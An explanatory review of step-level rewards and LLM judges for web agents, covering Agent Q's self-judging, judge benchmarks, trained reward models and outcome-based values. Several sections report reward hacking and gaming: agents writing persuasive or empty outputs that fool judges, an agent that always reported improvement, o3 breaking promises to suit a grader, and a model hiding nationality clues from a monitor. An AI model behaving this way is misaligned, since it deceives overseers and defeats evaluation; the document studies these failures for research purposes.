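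The judges seem to rely heavily on the agent's own account. When Lù and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini only the agent's actions and reasoning, without the screenshot or text of the final page, its precision was 60.7%. Precision was 61.5% with the page text and 64.5% with the screenshot. Seeing the page mainly helped the judge recognise more of the real successes. With the text, recall rose from 73.9% to 86.1%.

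The experts also marked attempts in which the agent took unnecessary actions that could have unintended side effects, such as buying things the user hadn't asked for. Only about 7% of the attempts that GPT-4o-mini flagged for this had the problem. It caught 71% of the real cases when given the page text, but only 32% when given a screenshot. Judges like this can't replace the safeguards that a search needs on a live site, because they would constantly interrupt the agent over harmless attempts and still miss many unwanted purchases and messages.

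## How a reward judged by the agent's own model goes wrong

In the benchmarks, prompted judges rank the reference action first on about half to two thirds of web pages, and training may consult a judge on thousands of pages. Errors that vary from page to page largely cancel out, but the agent can learn repeated errors as if they were part of the task.

Most of the evidence on how self-judged rewards go wrong comes from mathematics, coding and document review. No one appears to have published results from a long training run that rewarded a web agent with its own step rankings and used an independent check to measure any damage.

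### Picking the highest score

Suppose the agent proposes five actions whose true values are normally distributed with a variance of 1, and the judge's errors are independent of those values and have the same variance, also with a normal distribution. The scores then have a variance of 2. The highest of five normal draws is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scored action has an expected score of 1.16 × √2, or 1.64, above the mean. True value accounts for half of the variance in the scores, so the action's true value is on average 0.82 above the mean, and the judge's error accounts for the other 0.82.

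| Actions to choose from | Expected score of the top-scored action | Its expected true value | With a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 1.16 |
| 20 | 2.64 | 1.32 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |

Choosing by score still helps, because a random choice would have an expected value of 0. But measuring progress by the scores of the chosen actions makes the improvement look twice as large as it is.

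How much of the top-ranked action's lead is real depends on how much the actions' true values differ. At step 6 of the booking, setting the party size and opening the time menu are about equally good. If the standard deviation of the true values on such a page is a tenth of that of the judge's errors, only 1% of the lead is real. Agent Q's ranking looks the same whether the lead is mostly real or mostly error.

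Rare, large errors are more dangerous than this kind of noise. If the judge ranks one rare kind of worthless action highest, a wider search is more likely to propose and choose it.

The same effect appears when researchers tune the judge itself. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, tuned a judge's instructions for rating code on a five-point scale. On the 15 code directories used for tuning, the judge matched the human experts' rating exactly 80% of the time. On the full set of 54, which includes those 15, agreement was 51.9%, which implies about 41% on the other 39. However, human experts rated only the first 15. A model Wahi had calibrated against the experts rated the rest, so part of the drop may come from the change of rater.

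Wahi also describes the effect of a consistent error in the data, which labeled some faulty contracts as compliant, including one that lacked required tax clauses. An agent correctly reported the missing clauses and lost marks for it. The program optimizing the agent's instructions then deleted the tax rules, which raised the score but made the agent worse.

### Mistakes that the policy and the judge share

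Suppose a British user asks for a table on 06/05, meaning 6 May, and the model reads it as 5 June. The policy proposes clicking on 5 June, and a judge built on the same model ranks that click first. Taking more samples or comparing the actions in pairs won't help, because the model misreads the date each time. A rollout corrects the mistake only if the final check compares the booking with the right date.

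*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) provides indirect support from tasks with checkable answers. It reports that in many studies, models that are better at a task are also better at judging answers to it. A model that judges its own steps is therefore likely to judge worst on the steps where it most needs correcting. A benchmark may miss this weakness if its wrong actions come from other models.

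GPT-4o-mini gained little or nothing on WebArena-Lite from judging its own proposals. It may have made the same mistakes when judging as when proposing, or it may simply have been a weak judge whose errors were unrelated to those in its proposals.

The policy and the judge can also be wrong together because they see the same evidence. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had a coding agent edit a sign-up website to increase the number of simulated visitors who signed up. After each edit, a gate decided whether to keep it. The first gate kept any edit that the agent reported as an improvement. In the second, a stronger model decided after reading the files, the changes and its own past verdicts. The third used the simulator's sign-up count, which the agent also saw after each edit. Under the first two gates, neither the agent nor the stronger model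 saw the count. Park and Choi ran each gate three times, with six edits per run. The site averaged 33.3 sign-ups at the start.

| Gate | Harmful edits kept | Helpful edits rejected | Sign-ups at the peak | Sign-ups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 10 of 10 | 0 of 8 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model | 4 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The simulator's count | None, by design | None, by design | 113.0 | 113.0 |

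The agent claimed an improvement every time, so its report carried no information. This is a weaker form of self-judgement than Agent Q's, which has to rank some actions below others. The stronger model did better but still accepted some harmful edits and rejected some helpful ones. For example, it accepted a new banner with a list of benefits, and sign-ups fell by 23. The third gate's lead doesn't seem to come from showing the agent the sign-up count. When Park and Choi told the agent only whether the gate had kept each edit, the site still ended with 110.0 sign-ups on average.

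The simulator calculated sign-ups from features such as page size and the number of steps, using weights that weren't in the files. The stronger model could reason about what usually works on websites but could not find out what worked on this one. One of its "errors" was defensible. It rejected removing an email check because this would let in unverified accounts, while the simulator counted seven more sign-ups from removing it.

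On a second task, the files showed whether the agent had met five listed requirements, and the stronger model made no mistakes. The gate that relied on the agent's own report still accepted every edit, including those that achieved nothing. Each gate was tested on only 18 edits, so the percentages are rough, but the difference between the two tasks is large.

A judge's independence depends on the information it has as well as on which model it is. On a booking form, any competent judge can check that the party size is four, but neither a self-judge nor a stronger model can determine from that page whether the restaurant will still have a table at 7 p.m. after the next click.

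### Confidence without new information

A self-judge may also favour whatever the policy already finds likely. In the simplest case, its value for an action is proportional to the log of the action's probability before training:

Q̂(h, a) = c · log π_ref(a|h),

where c is a positive constant. Agent Q's combined value is αQ̃ + (1 − α)Q̂, and the policy that best fits a set of values is proportional to π_ref · exp(Q/β). Putting these together gives

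π*(a|h) ∝ π_ref(a|h)^(1 + (1 − α)c/β) · exp( αQ̃(h, a)/β ).

The first factor is the old policy raised to a power above 1, which makes likely actions more likely and unlikely actions less likely. Only the second factor contains anything the agent learned from the website.

Suppose the WebShop agent is on the first page of search results and the right product is on the next page. The table uses β = 0.5 and c = 1, so at α = 0.5 the power is 2.

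| Action | Probability before training | Success in rollouts | Target with rollouts only | Target with the self-judge at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick a product from this page | 50% | 0.5 | 37% | 62% |
| Change the search terms | 30% | 0.5 | 22% | 22% |
| Open the next page of results | 20% | 1.0 | 40% | 16% |

Training on rollouts alone would double the probability of the only action that always worked, but mixing the self-judge's rankings into the reward makes that action less likely than it was before training.

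This case is idealized, since Agent Q's judge returns ranks instead of log-probabilities, and training on its hard labels doesn't lead to exactly this target. But any judge whose rankings follow the policy's own preferences pushes the policy in the same direction.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this effect sharpening. Their simplest self-reward is the log-probability the model gives to a complete response (α = 0 and c = 1 in the formula above). They point out that a model can't create information by training on its own judgements, but can make better use of the information it already has.

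Sharpening can help a lot if the model is usually right. Suppose the policy chooses between two actions on every page and picks the right one 80% of the time. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises this to 94%, and the chance of getting 14 steps in a row right rises from 4% to 43%. But on a page where the policy picks the right action only 20% of the time, the same operation lowers that to 6%.

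Huang and colleagues tested sharpening with seven models on six tasks, none of them on the web. They sampled 50 responses and kept the one with the highest probability. This often beat greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. On math problems, one small model assigned noticeably higher probabilities to its correct solutions than to its wrong ones.

Part of that gain arises because finding the most probable complete response can take an impractical amount of computation, even though scoring a given response is easy. An agent choosing among five proposals on a single web page doesn't need such a search. Sharpening one step at a time can therefore draw on less hidden knowledge than sharpening a whole solution.

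Related research studies self-preference, which *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines as a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. *UDA* (2025) measured biases from −38% to +90% on ArenaHard, a set of chat prompts, so some models underrate their own answers. The *Narcissists* paper adds that early studies did not separate bias from differences in quality, since a strong model is right to prefer its own answers to a weak model's. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested whether four models would accept machine-verified corrections to their own drafts and found little or no reluctance.

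Self-preference in this sense wouldn't affect Agent Q's rankings much, because all the proposals on a page come from the same policy and an equal bonus for each cancels out. The loop in the formula needs a narrower bias, towards the model's more typical outputs. *UDA* suggests that this bias could arise because a model's internal probabilities may favour familiar styles. Researchers could test this on web agents by checking whether the judge's ranking follows the policy's probabilities on pages where the rollouts are tied.

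### Explanations that persuade the judge

The best evidence from web tasks comes from *Gaming the Judge*, which found that rewriting only the agent's written reasoning raised the rate at which judges accepted failed attempts by up to 90% across 800 attempts. Inventing signs of progress worked better than changing the style. Warning the judge in its prompt and giving it more computation reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

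Researchers wrote the misleading text in that experiment, but training could produce similar text in Agent Q, because DPO also trains on the agent's notes. If two proposals contain similar clicks and the judge ranks the one with the more confident explanation higher, the policy learns to write confident explanations.

Wahi saw something similar in document review. A program that rewrote an agent's instructions found that the judge favoured certain standard terms, and added a requirement to include them in every explanation. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects. The program changed only the instructions, not the model's weights.

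If the policy and the judge start from the same model and read the same page, wording that sways one will probably sway the other. For example, a shop may label one product "recommended", or a booking site may highlight a more expensive option. This makes a self-judge a poor defence against pages designed to mislead agents. *Gaming the Judge* did not test this directly, because it manipulated the agent's reasoning and not the pages.

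### A frozen judge and a changing one

Putta and colleagues freeze the judge while the policy changes, so a judge that was accurate at the start may become less useful. Early in training, it mostly has to tell sensible clicks from pointless ones. Later, when most proposed actions are sensible, it has to distinguish between actions that are closer in value.

*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) addresses a related problem, errors in judging whether an agent has completed a task. It estimates the evaluator's error rates before training and uses them to correct the rewards. The paper acknowledges that an improving agent reaches different screens, where the error rates may differ and the correction may no longer be accurate.

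Updating the judge together with the policy creates a different risk. The table uses the self-reinforcing judge from the formula, with the same settings and tied rollouts, but each round of training starts from the latest policy. It tracks the action that began at 50%, when the other two were at 30% and 20%.

| Judge | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen at the original policy | 50% | 66% | 78% | 87% |
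| Updated to match the latest policy | 50% | 66% | 87% | 98% |

Each round adds 1 to the exponent on the original probabilities if the judge is frozen, and doubles that exponent if the judge is updated, so freezing the judge slows the loop but doesn't stop it. If the reference policy also stayed fixed, the target would remain at 66%.

Checking updates with an outside evaluator can make them safer. In *When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), one model carries out tasks, writes criteria for judging its own attempts, and revises the software around itself. The criteria change as old weaknesses disappear and new ones emerge. A revision takes effect only if it improves the score on separate validation tasks graded by the benchmark's own evaluator. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, average success on held-out tasks rose from 44.2% to 53.7%, while the best competing method reached 49.2%.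 The model's weights didn't change, so the experiment doesn't test a judge that changes through training.

In their survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) still consider it an open problem whether judges stay reliable under sustained training.

### When training finds the judge's weaknesses

Reward hacking against a model judge is well documented outside web navigation. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on questions with reference answers, with a 72-billion-parameter judge supplying the reward. The model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained no solution, but the judge kept accepting them.

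Zhao and colleagues then gave ten such empty responses to a range of judges. On one set of questions, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the base model for Agent Q on OpenTable, accepted them 66% of the time on average. GPT-4o accepted them 10% of the time, and OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 less than 1%. The weakness is therefore much smaller in some later models. Accepting an empty answer is an easier mistake than ranking an empty action above four real ones.

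Agents that act in an environment can also find weaknesses in the model that judges them. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a simulated robot was trained to assemble a nut using a vision model's judgements as the reward. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. In *Gaia2* (2026), a tool-using agent learned to fill its outputs with increasingly complex material that confused the judge. Adding a check on the style of the outputs stopped this.

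Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which weakness a model will exploit. Their measure, called exposure, is the expected number of rewarded responses of a given kind in each training step:

exposure = N · p · f,

where N is the number of responses per step, p is the share of them that follow the pattern, and f is the share of those that the judge wrongly accepts. A flaw in the judge has no effect if the policy never produces the pattern that triggers it.

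Lyu and colleagues planted 14 known patterns at different rates in a small model's initial training data, then trained the model on mathematics problems with a judge as the only source of reward. The model exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest rate of wrong acceptance in only six. In ten further runs, predictions of the pattern, recorded before training, were correct nine times.

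All 12 cases involved problems that the original model had solved only once or twice in eight tries. On such problems, an empty answer that the judge accepts may be the only rewarded response in its group, so training reinforces it strongly. The effect is weaker on easier problems, where correct answers in the group also earn rewards.

A model that judges its own outputs may reward bad ones unusually often, because the policy's habits and the judge's errors come from the same model. Suppose the policy produces one bad pattern in 4% of responses and another in 1%, and the judge accepts one of them 60% of the time and the other 15%. If the judge accepts the rarer pattern more often, each pattern earns a reward in 0.6% of responses. If it accepts the more common pattern more often, that pattern earns a reward in 2.4% of responses, four times as many.

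A model can also learn to pursue the grader's approval in general, rather than exploit one particular loophole. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

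| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader would reward. The trend's strength varied across the other tests, which also involved coding. The result doesn't show that a web agent trained on step rankings would behave this way, but a policy that starts from the same model as its judge can predict what that judge will rate highly without documents.

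### What limits the damage

Checking an action can be easier than finding it. A model may struggle to locate the party-size menu among hundreds of elements but easily see that the form now shows "4 people". In *EvilGenie* (2025), a test of reward hacking in programming, GPT-5 as a judge made one false accusation and had no known misses on the unambiguous problems. The judge had the evidence it needed, as in Park and Choi's second task. According to the paper, larger programs with more complex goals are probably harder to judge.

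Outcome rewards also restrain the judge in Agent Q, but how much depends on α. If the judge's values range from 0 to 1, its preference can add at most 1 − α to the combined value of the worse action relative to the better one. The rollouts are certain to prevail only if

α · ΔQ̃ > 1 − α, or ΔQ̃ > (1 − α)/α,

where ΔQ̃ is the better action's lead in average rollout result. At α = 0.8, a lead of more than 0.25 is enough. At α = 0.5, the judge can cancel out even the difference between an action that always succeeds and one that always fails. Agent Q's α is unpublished, so the strength of this protection is unknown.

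The rollouts also can't correct the judge's rankings when they all score the same, as on a page from which every attempt fails. The policy most needs new information on these difficult pages. Lyu and colleagues also found exploitation on hard problems, although they used a different training method and no outcome reward.

Short training gives a policy less time to learn to exploit a weakness in its reward. In the main runs by Lyu and colleagues, a pattern had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times by the time exploitation began. Without planted patterns, the model exploited nothing in 300 training steps. Agent Q trains on stored attempts, and its workshop results come from a single round, so the policy had little opportunity to find a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. Longer online training would remove much of that protection.

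### Does approving each step prevent reward hacking?

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, argue that judging each step in advance can prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which two or more actions together earn a reward that none of them would earn alone. An early action may make it possible for a later one to fool the evaluator, though both can look harmless when the evaluator considers them separately.

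In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for later rewards. Under MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), an action gets credit only for its immediate reward, plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer approves of. It gains nothing from setting up a trick for a later step, because the later reward never reaches the earlier action.

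In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Its rewards depended on whether the tests were correct and whether the program passed them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that bad programs would pass. The model trained with MONA earned less of the training reward, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

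In another experiment, a model summarized loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected each one based on the summary. Nationality always predicted the right answer in the training data. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide clues to nationality in its summaries without alerting a monitor and then use them in its decisions, but it didn't learn to do this when trained with MONA.

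Unlike MONA, Agent Q lets later results count toward the value of earlier actions. Its judge assesses each action before the agent takes it, and each DPO pair concerns a single page, but the values used to build those pairs also include rollout results. Suppose an early action leads to a final page that the outcome evaluator mistakes for a completed booking. Backpropagation adds that false success to the value of every action on the path, including the early one, and DPO can then make that action more likely.

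In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's estimate with the result of letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task, and hacking returned. The model learned to express nationality through the tone of its summaries, which influenced the frozen copy's decisions. Agent Q's rollouts do much the same job as the frozen copy, so MONA doesn't protect Agent Q at any α above 0.

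A version of Agent Q that followed MONA would use only the judge's ranking to reward steps 1 to 13 of the booking. The final click could still earn the outcome reward, because that reward follows immediately. But rollouts would no longer limit the effect of the judge's errors on the first 13 steps. This version also wouldn't stop hacks that need only one step, such as a misleading explanation that persuades the judge.

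In a grid-world experiment, Farquhar and colleagues varied how many future steps could affect an action's reward. Hacking became more likely as that number grew, but the agent needed more steps to perform well when the overseer's estimates were noisy. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate settings gave good performance without hacking. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems and would first increase monitoring.

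## Step rewards that rest on more than the agent's own judgement

A self-judge can use only the existing knowledge of the agent's base model and what is visible on the page. Other step rewards draw on outside information, such as what people did on similar pages, which page an action actually leads to, or whether attempts that included the action succeeded. This information takes work to collect, and the rewards often still depend partly on a language model's judgement.

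### Judges trained on human demonstrations

As far as its developers know, Web-Shepherd was the first reward model trained specifically to judge web navigation. For the *Web-Shepherd* paper, annotators invented tasks on 50 real websites, completed them and recorded every action. They also wrote a program for each task to check whether an attempt had succeeded. Reviewers discarded 15% of the material, leaving 851 tasks. The median hard task took about 20 steps.

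The researchers then had several language models propose other actions for each recorded step and used rules to keep only those that looked wrong. This produced 30,960 rejected actions for 9,473 human ones. The abstract mentions 40,000 preference pairs, which appears to be the sum of those two figures, so the number is closer to 31,000.

Web-Shepherd was trained to write a checklist for a new task and judge actions against it. GPT-4o wrote the training checklists, and for the 851 recorded tasks it had access to a successful route. Web-Shepherd scores actions with the formula that WebOperator later adopted, and averages five sampled assessments. When GPT-4o-mini used the same formula, removing the half credit for items in progress lowered its accuracy on the developers' benchmark from 40.7% to 33.5%.

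On that benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter Web-Shepherd ranked the reference action first on 85% of steps with the supplied checklist and on 79% with its own checklist. GPT-4o did so on 51% and 36% of steps, respectively.

Web-Shepherd also helped agents on live tasks. When Web-Shepherd chose among five proposals at each step, GPT-4o-mini completed 57 of the 165 WebArena-Lite tasks (34.5%), up from 39 (23.6%). That gain is just large enough to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Thirteen of the 18 extra tasks were on two sites, the map and the shop's administration pages. GPT-4o went from 52 tasks to 65, a gain that chance could explain. When GPT-4o-mini used Web-Shepherd's comments only as advice for revising its actions, it completed 46 tasks.

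The 3-billion-parameter version of the judge, run on a rented graphics processor at $1.19 an hour, cost about a tenth as much per judgement as GPT-4o-mini and a hundredth as much as GPT-4o. Training took about 16 processor-hours. By comparison, the developers estimate that a tree search over all 812 WebArena tasks with GPT-4o costs about $14,000, or $17 per task. The human demonstrations are probably the largest expense, but the paper gives no figure for them.

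Checklists cause mistakes of their own. Web-Shepherd sometimes listed a filter that the site didn't have, and gave low scores to scrolling that would have revealed the right information. Zhang and colleagues describe a task on the code-hosting site GitLab where the agent had to create a milestone. It could do this from the "Issues" menu, but the checklist specified going through "Project information", so Web-Shepherd gave that longer route a higher score.

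WebArbiter, a judge model, compares two actions at a time without a checklist. It summarizes the page, writes weighted criteria for the decision at hand, then compares the actions and names the better one. It was trained on the same human demonstrations in two stages. First, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to imitate comparisons that OpenAI's o3 had written for 10,000 pairs (distillation). The model then trained by reinforcement learning on the remaining 20,000 or so, receiving +1 when its verdict matched the human action and −1 otherwise. The second stage can therefore correct some of the mistakes the model picked up from o3.

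The table shows how often each version of the model ranked the reference action first. The demonstrations came from sites in Mind2Web, so the WebArena column is the better test of whether the judge works on other sites.

| Training | Mind2Web steps | WebArena steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2% | 42.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 86.0% | 35.8% |
| Distillation only | 63.4% | 61.8% |
| Distillation without written criteria, then reinforcement learning | 94.3% | 41.5% |
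| Full WebArbiter training | 89.5% | 68.7% |

Reinforcement learning alone more than doubled accuracy on familiar sites but made the judge worse on unfamiliar ones. Most of the improvement on WebArena came from imitating o3's reasoning, including its criteria. Much of the judge's improvement on new sites therefore comes from another model's reasoning, although the human actions determine which verdicts count as correct.

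WebArbiter beat GPT-5 by 9.1 points on average over the benchmark's four parts, but most of that lead came from Mind2Web. On the other three parts pooled, WebArbiter was right on about 69% of steps and GPT-5 on 68%. A model that small that matches GPT-5 is still useful for an agent that needs thousands of judgements.

Persuasive explanations could still mislead WebArbiter despite its human demonstrations. In one GitLab task, the agent had to set the user's status. One proposal gave a convincing reason but pointed to element 6780, while the "Set status" button was element 6678. WebArbiter approved the proposal even though it had listed "correct element reference" among its criteria. In another task, it favored hovering over the to-do list instead of clicking on it because hovering seemed safer, but hovering did nothing.

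### Harder wrong answers

If a rejected action names a button that isn't on the page, a judge can spot the mistake without understanding the task. Peng and colleagues found that only 24% of WebArbiter's training pairs had two actions of the same type that were both aimed at real elements on the page. Their method, SurfPRM, raises this share to 75% without new human demonstrations.

SurfPRM combines 854 successful recordings from the Web-Shepherd collection into a graph for each website, showing which elements contain others and which ones people used in sequence. It then applies six rules to the graph to pick plausible but wrong actions, such as clicking February 25 instead of January 28 in an airline's calendar, opening the 1984 film of *Dune* instead of the 2021 one, or pressing the search button before typing anything. Two of the rules, one choosing similarly worded elements and the other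 choosing clicks that lead away from the goal, produced 92% of the pairs of correct and wrong actions.

Peng and colleagues trained the same models on about 10,000 pairs from each dataset. On the 443 benchmark steps outside Mind2Web, a 3-billion-parameter model ranked the reference action first on 33% before training, 45% after training on WebArbiter's pairs and 49% after training on SurfPRM's. A newer 9-billion-parameter model started at 63% and benefited less from training, scoring 61% with WebArbiter's pairs and 66% with SurfPRM's.

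The need for the graph itself is less clear. Peng and colleagues also trained the smaller model on rejected actions taken from the current page alone, with about the same share of well-matched pairs. This model averaged 42.0% across the three parts of the benchmark, compared with 51.3% for the one trained using the graph. But one of those parts has only 30 steps and counts for a third of the average. Over all 443 steps, the model trained using the graph made only about 11 more correct choices.

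The next table shows success rates on WebArena-Lite when each judge chose among five proposals at every step. Each rate is an average that weights the five sites equally, so Web-Shepherd's 34.5% appears as 34.3%.

| Judge | GPT-4o-mini as policy | GPT-4o as policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 31.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 24.5% | 33.0% |
| Web-Shepherd, 8B | 34.3% | 40.7% |
| SurfPRM, 9B | 36.3% | 46.1% |
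| WebArbiter, 7B | 40.5% | 47.0% |

WebArbiter has the highest scores. The SurfPRM paper reports larger gains than WebArbiter, but its comparison uses a version of WebArbiter trained on 10,000 pairs without reinforcement learning. Both later papers also copied the results for agents without a judge from *Web-Shepherd* instead of rerunning those agents, so differences in set-up may account for part of the gains.

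On GitLab, SurfPRM lowered GPT-4o's success rate from 56% to 41%. Peng and colleagues suggest that code-hosting pages differ too much from the consumer sites in the training data. That can't be the whole explanation, because SurfPRM raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate on GitLab from 34% to 38%. GPT-4o was already doing well there, so SurfPRM had more good choices to overturn. With just over 30 GitLab tasks, the drop could also be due to chance.

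### Why a judge can fail a benchmark and still guide a search

Web-Shepherd does badly on WebPRMBench, the later benchmark. The 8-billion-parameter version ranked the reference action first on 44% of the WebArena steps, compared with 57% for GPT-4o-mini. Yet in the search on WebArena-Lite, Web-Shepherd raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate by about 11 points, while GPT-4o-mini's own judgements raised it by one.

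The results probably depend partly on which models made the mistakes the judge has to recognise. Web-Shepherd's training data included rejected actions written by GPT-4o-mini, a model it later guided. On its developers' benchmark, where the rejected actions also came from GPT-4o-mini and two Qwen models, it got 96% of the WebArena steps right. WebPRMBench takes its rejected actions from a much wider range of models. Consistent with this explanation, Web-Shepherd helped GPT-4o less than it helped GPT-4o-mini.

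WebPRMBench and WebArena-Lite also cover different sites. Almost half of the WebPRMBench steps outside Mind2Web involve office software, where Web-Shepherd was right only 26% of the time. WebArena-Lite has no office software tasks.

A weak judge may also do better in search than on the benchmark, because several of the proposed actions may be good. Web-Shepherd preferred the reference action in 68% of pairs on the benchmark's WebArena steps. Suppose a judge with that accuracy scores each action with a normally distributed error. If only one of five actions is good, the judge ranks it first 39% of the time. If three are good, it picks one of them about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a random choice. But this can't explain why GPT-4o-mini helped so little, since it has the better benchmark score and faced the same kind of choice. No one seems to have tested these explanations separately.

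### Showing the judge where an action leads

Many of the judges' mistakes are about what an action will do. A model that predicts the next page can help, but its prediction may repeat what is already on the page and miss the one change that matters. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (September 2026) describes a way to train a model to focus on that change.

The training data come from recorded attempts on the WebArena sites. Where several attempts passed through the same page and then took different actions, the researchers could see what each action led to. They found 7,730 such pages. The training works as follows:

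1. The predictor receives the page, the task and one action, and describes what the action will lead to.
2. A separate model, Qwen3-32B, receives this description and two real pages. One is the page that the action led to, and the other is the result of a different action.
3. The predictor earns a reward if Qwen3-32B picks the right page.

Qwen3-32B doesn't see the task or the action, so the description has to contain enough information to tell the pages apart. No one has to label which action was better. A language model does the matching, but the website's real response determines the right answer.

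Qwen3-32B matched the trained predictor's predictions to the right page 80.8% of the time on new examples. GPT-4o did so 81.3% of the time, so the predictor hadn't just learned to suit Qwen3-32B. A model trained on the same data to reproduce the whole next page scored 47.8%, slightly below chance.

The descriptions also improved step judgements. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on Web-Shepherd's human demonstrations ranked the reference action first on an average of 55.8% of WebPRMBench steps without the descriptions and 72.7% with them. The 72.7% is close to WebArbiter's 74.6%, although the 7-billion-parameter judge was trained without written reasoning or reinforcement learning.

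On WebArena-Lite, the researchers had GPT-4o propose five actions and rank them itself:

| Set-up | Tasks completed | Success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one action at a time | 23 of 165 | 13.9% |
| GPT-4o ranks its own five proposals | 36 of 165 | 21.8% |
| The same, with a predicted result for each proposal | 47 of 165 | 28.5% |

The middle row is the most encouraging result so far for a self-judge choosing web actions, since GPT-4o-mini gained almost nothing from judging its own actions. Neither gain from one row to the next is statistically significant, but the combined gain is. GPT-4o started from a much lower score than in the *Web-Shepherd* tests, where it completed 31.5% of the same benchmark without a judge. The weaker agent software may have left more easy mistakes for a judge to catch. The predictor had also trained on the same five sites, so its advantage could be smaller on a new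 website.

### Values computed from outcomes

A step's value can also come from what happens after it. This part of Agent Q's reward doesn't depend on the self-judge, and three later methods extend it.

Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *QLASS*, first train an agent on human demonstrations, then let it explore a tree of attempts for each task. To limit the number of attempts, the agent branches only in the first three to five steps and stops expanding branches that end with a reward of zero. The value of each action is

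Q(s_t, a_t) = r_t + γ · max Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}),

where r_t is the immediate reward, γ discounts later rewards, and the maximum covers the next actions that the agent tried. A second model learns to predict these values. At test time, the agent samples several actions at each step and takes the one with the highest predicted value.

QLASS raised the average reward on WebShop from 63.1 to 70.3 out of 100, a measure that gives partial credit and so isn't a success rate. Choosing the best of six complete attempts by their real final reward gave only 67.9. QLASS also needs fewer demonstrations than its starting agent. With 1,000 instead of 1,938, the agent trained only on demonstrations fell to 21.7, while QLASS still reached 67.3. But training on pairs of whole attempts reached 66.7 with the same 1,000, so most of the recovery came from exploring tasks rather than from step values.

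Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, train a model to predict both an action's value, which they call promise, and the change in value since the previous step, which they call progress. In the toy booking where each step has a 95% chance of being right, the chance of success is 0.63 after five correct steps. Setting the party size correctly raises that chance to 0.66, a gain of 0.03. Leaving the party size at two lowers the chance to zero, a loss of 0.63. Progress therefore makes the one decisive mistake stand out from the ordinary steps around it.

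A common alternative is the generous rule from the mathematics example, which gives a step full marks if any rollout from it succeeds. With 16 rollouts that each have a 10% chance of success, a step gets full marks 81% of the time. Xi and colleagues avoid the extra rollouts by using the real outcome as the final step's target and basing earlier steps' targets partly on the model's own estimates for the steps that follow. Those estimates can be wrong, but the real outcomes keep correcting them. On WebShop, labelling with rollouts used 1.9 times as many tokens as this method and led to a lower success rate, 70.5% against 76.0%.

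The 76.0% comes from a beam search with a 3-billion-parameter agent. The search keeps the eight most promising partial attempts and tries eight actions from each. The agent succeeded on 46.0% of tasks without search, and on 61.0% when the search kept two attempts and tried two actions from each. With a model trained to judge only finished attempts, the agent succeeded on 57.0% in the larger search. This search would not be possible in a live shop.

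In TGPO, Chen and colleagues compute progress from stored attempts merged into a tree:

progress = L_min / (steps taken so far + fewest steps left to the goal),

where L_min is the smallest number of steps that could complete the task. For a 14-step booking, a correct sixth step scores 14/(6 + 8) = 1. If the agent opens the wrong page and needs a further step to get back, the score is 14/(6 + 10), or 0.875.

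The full reward multiplies this progress score by a weight between 2 and 5, adds 1 for a correctly formatted action, subtracts 1 for a loop, and adds 1 if a vision model judges that the action had the expected effect. With a weight of 3, the weighted progress scores of the two steps above differ by 0.375. A single wrong judgement from the vision model changes the reward by 1, so it can make the detour score higher than the correct step. TGPO's values therefore still depend partly on a model's judgement, even though the distances come from real attempts.

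QLASS and AgentPRM avoid this on WebShop because a program grades every purchase. On a site without such a program, a language model would probably have to decide which attempts succeeded, as GPT-4V did for Agent Q.

### Training on the outcome alone

The simplest alternative is to drop step rewards and train on the outcome of each attempt, relying on many attempts to average out the noise.

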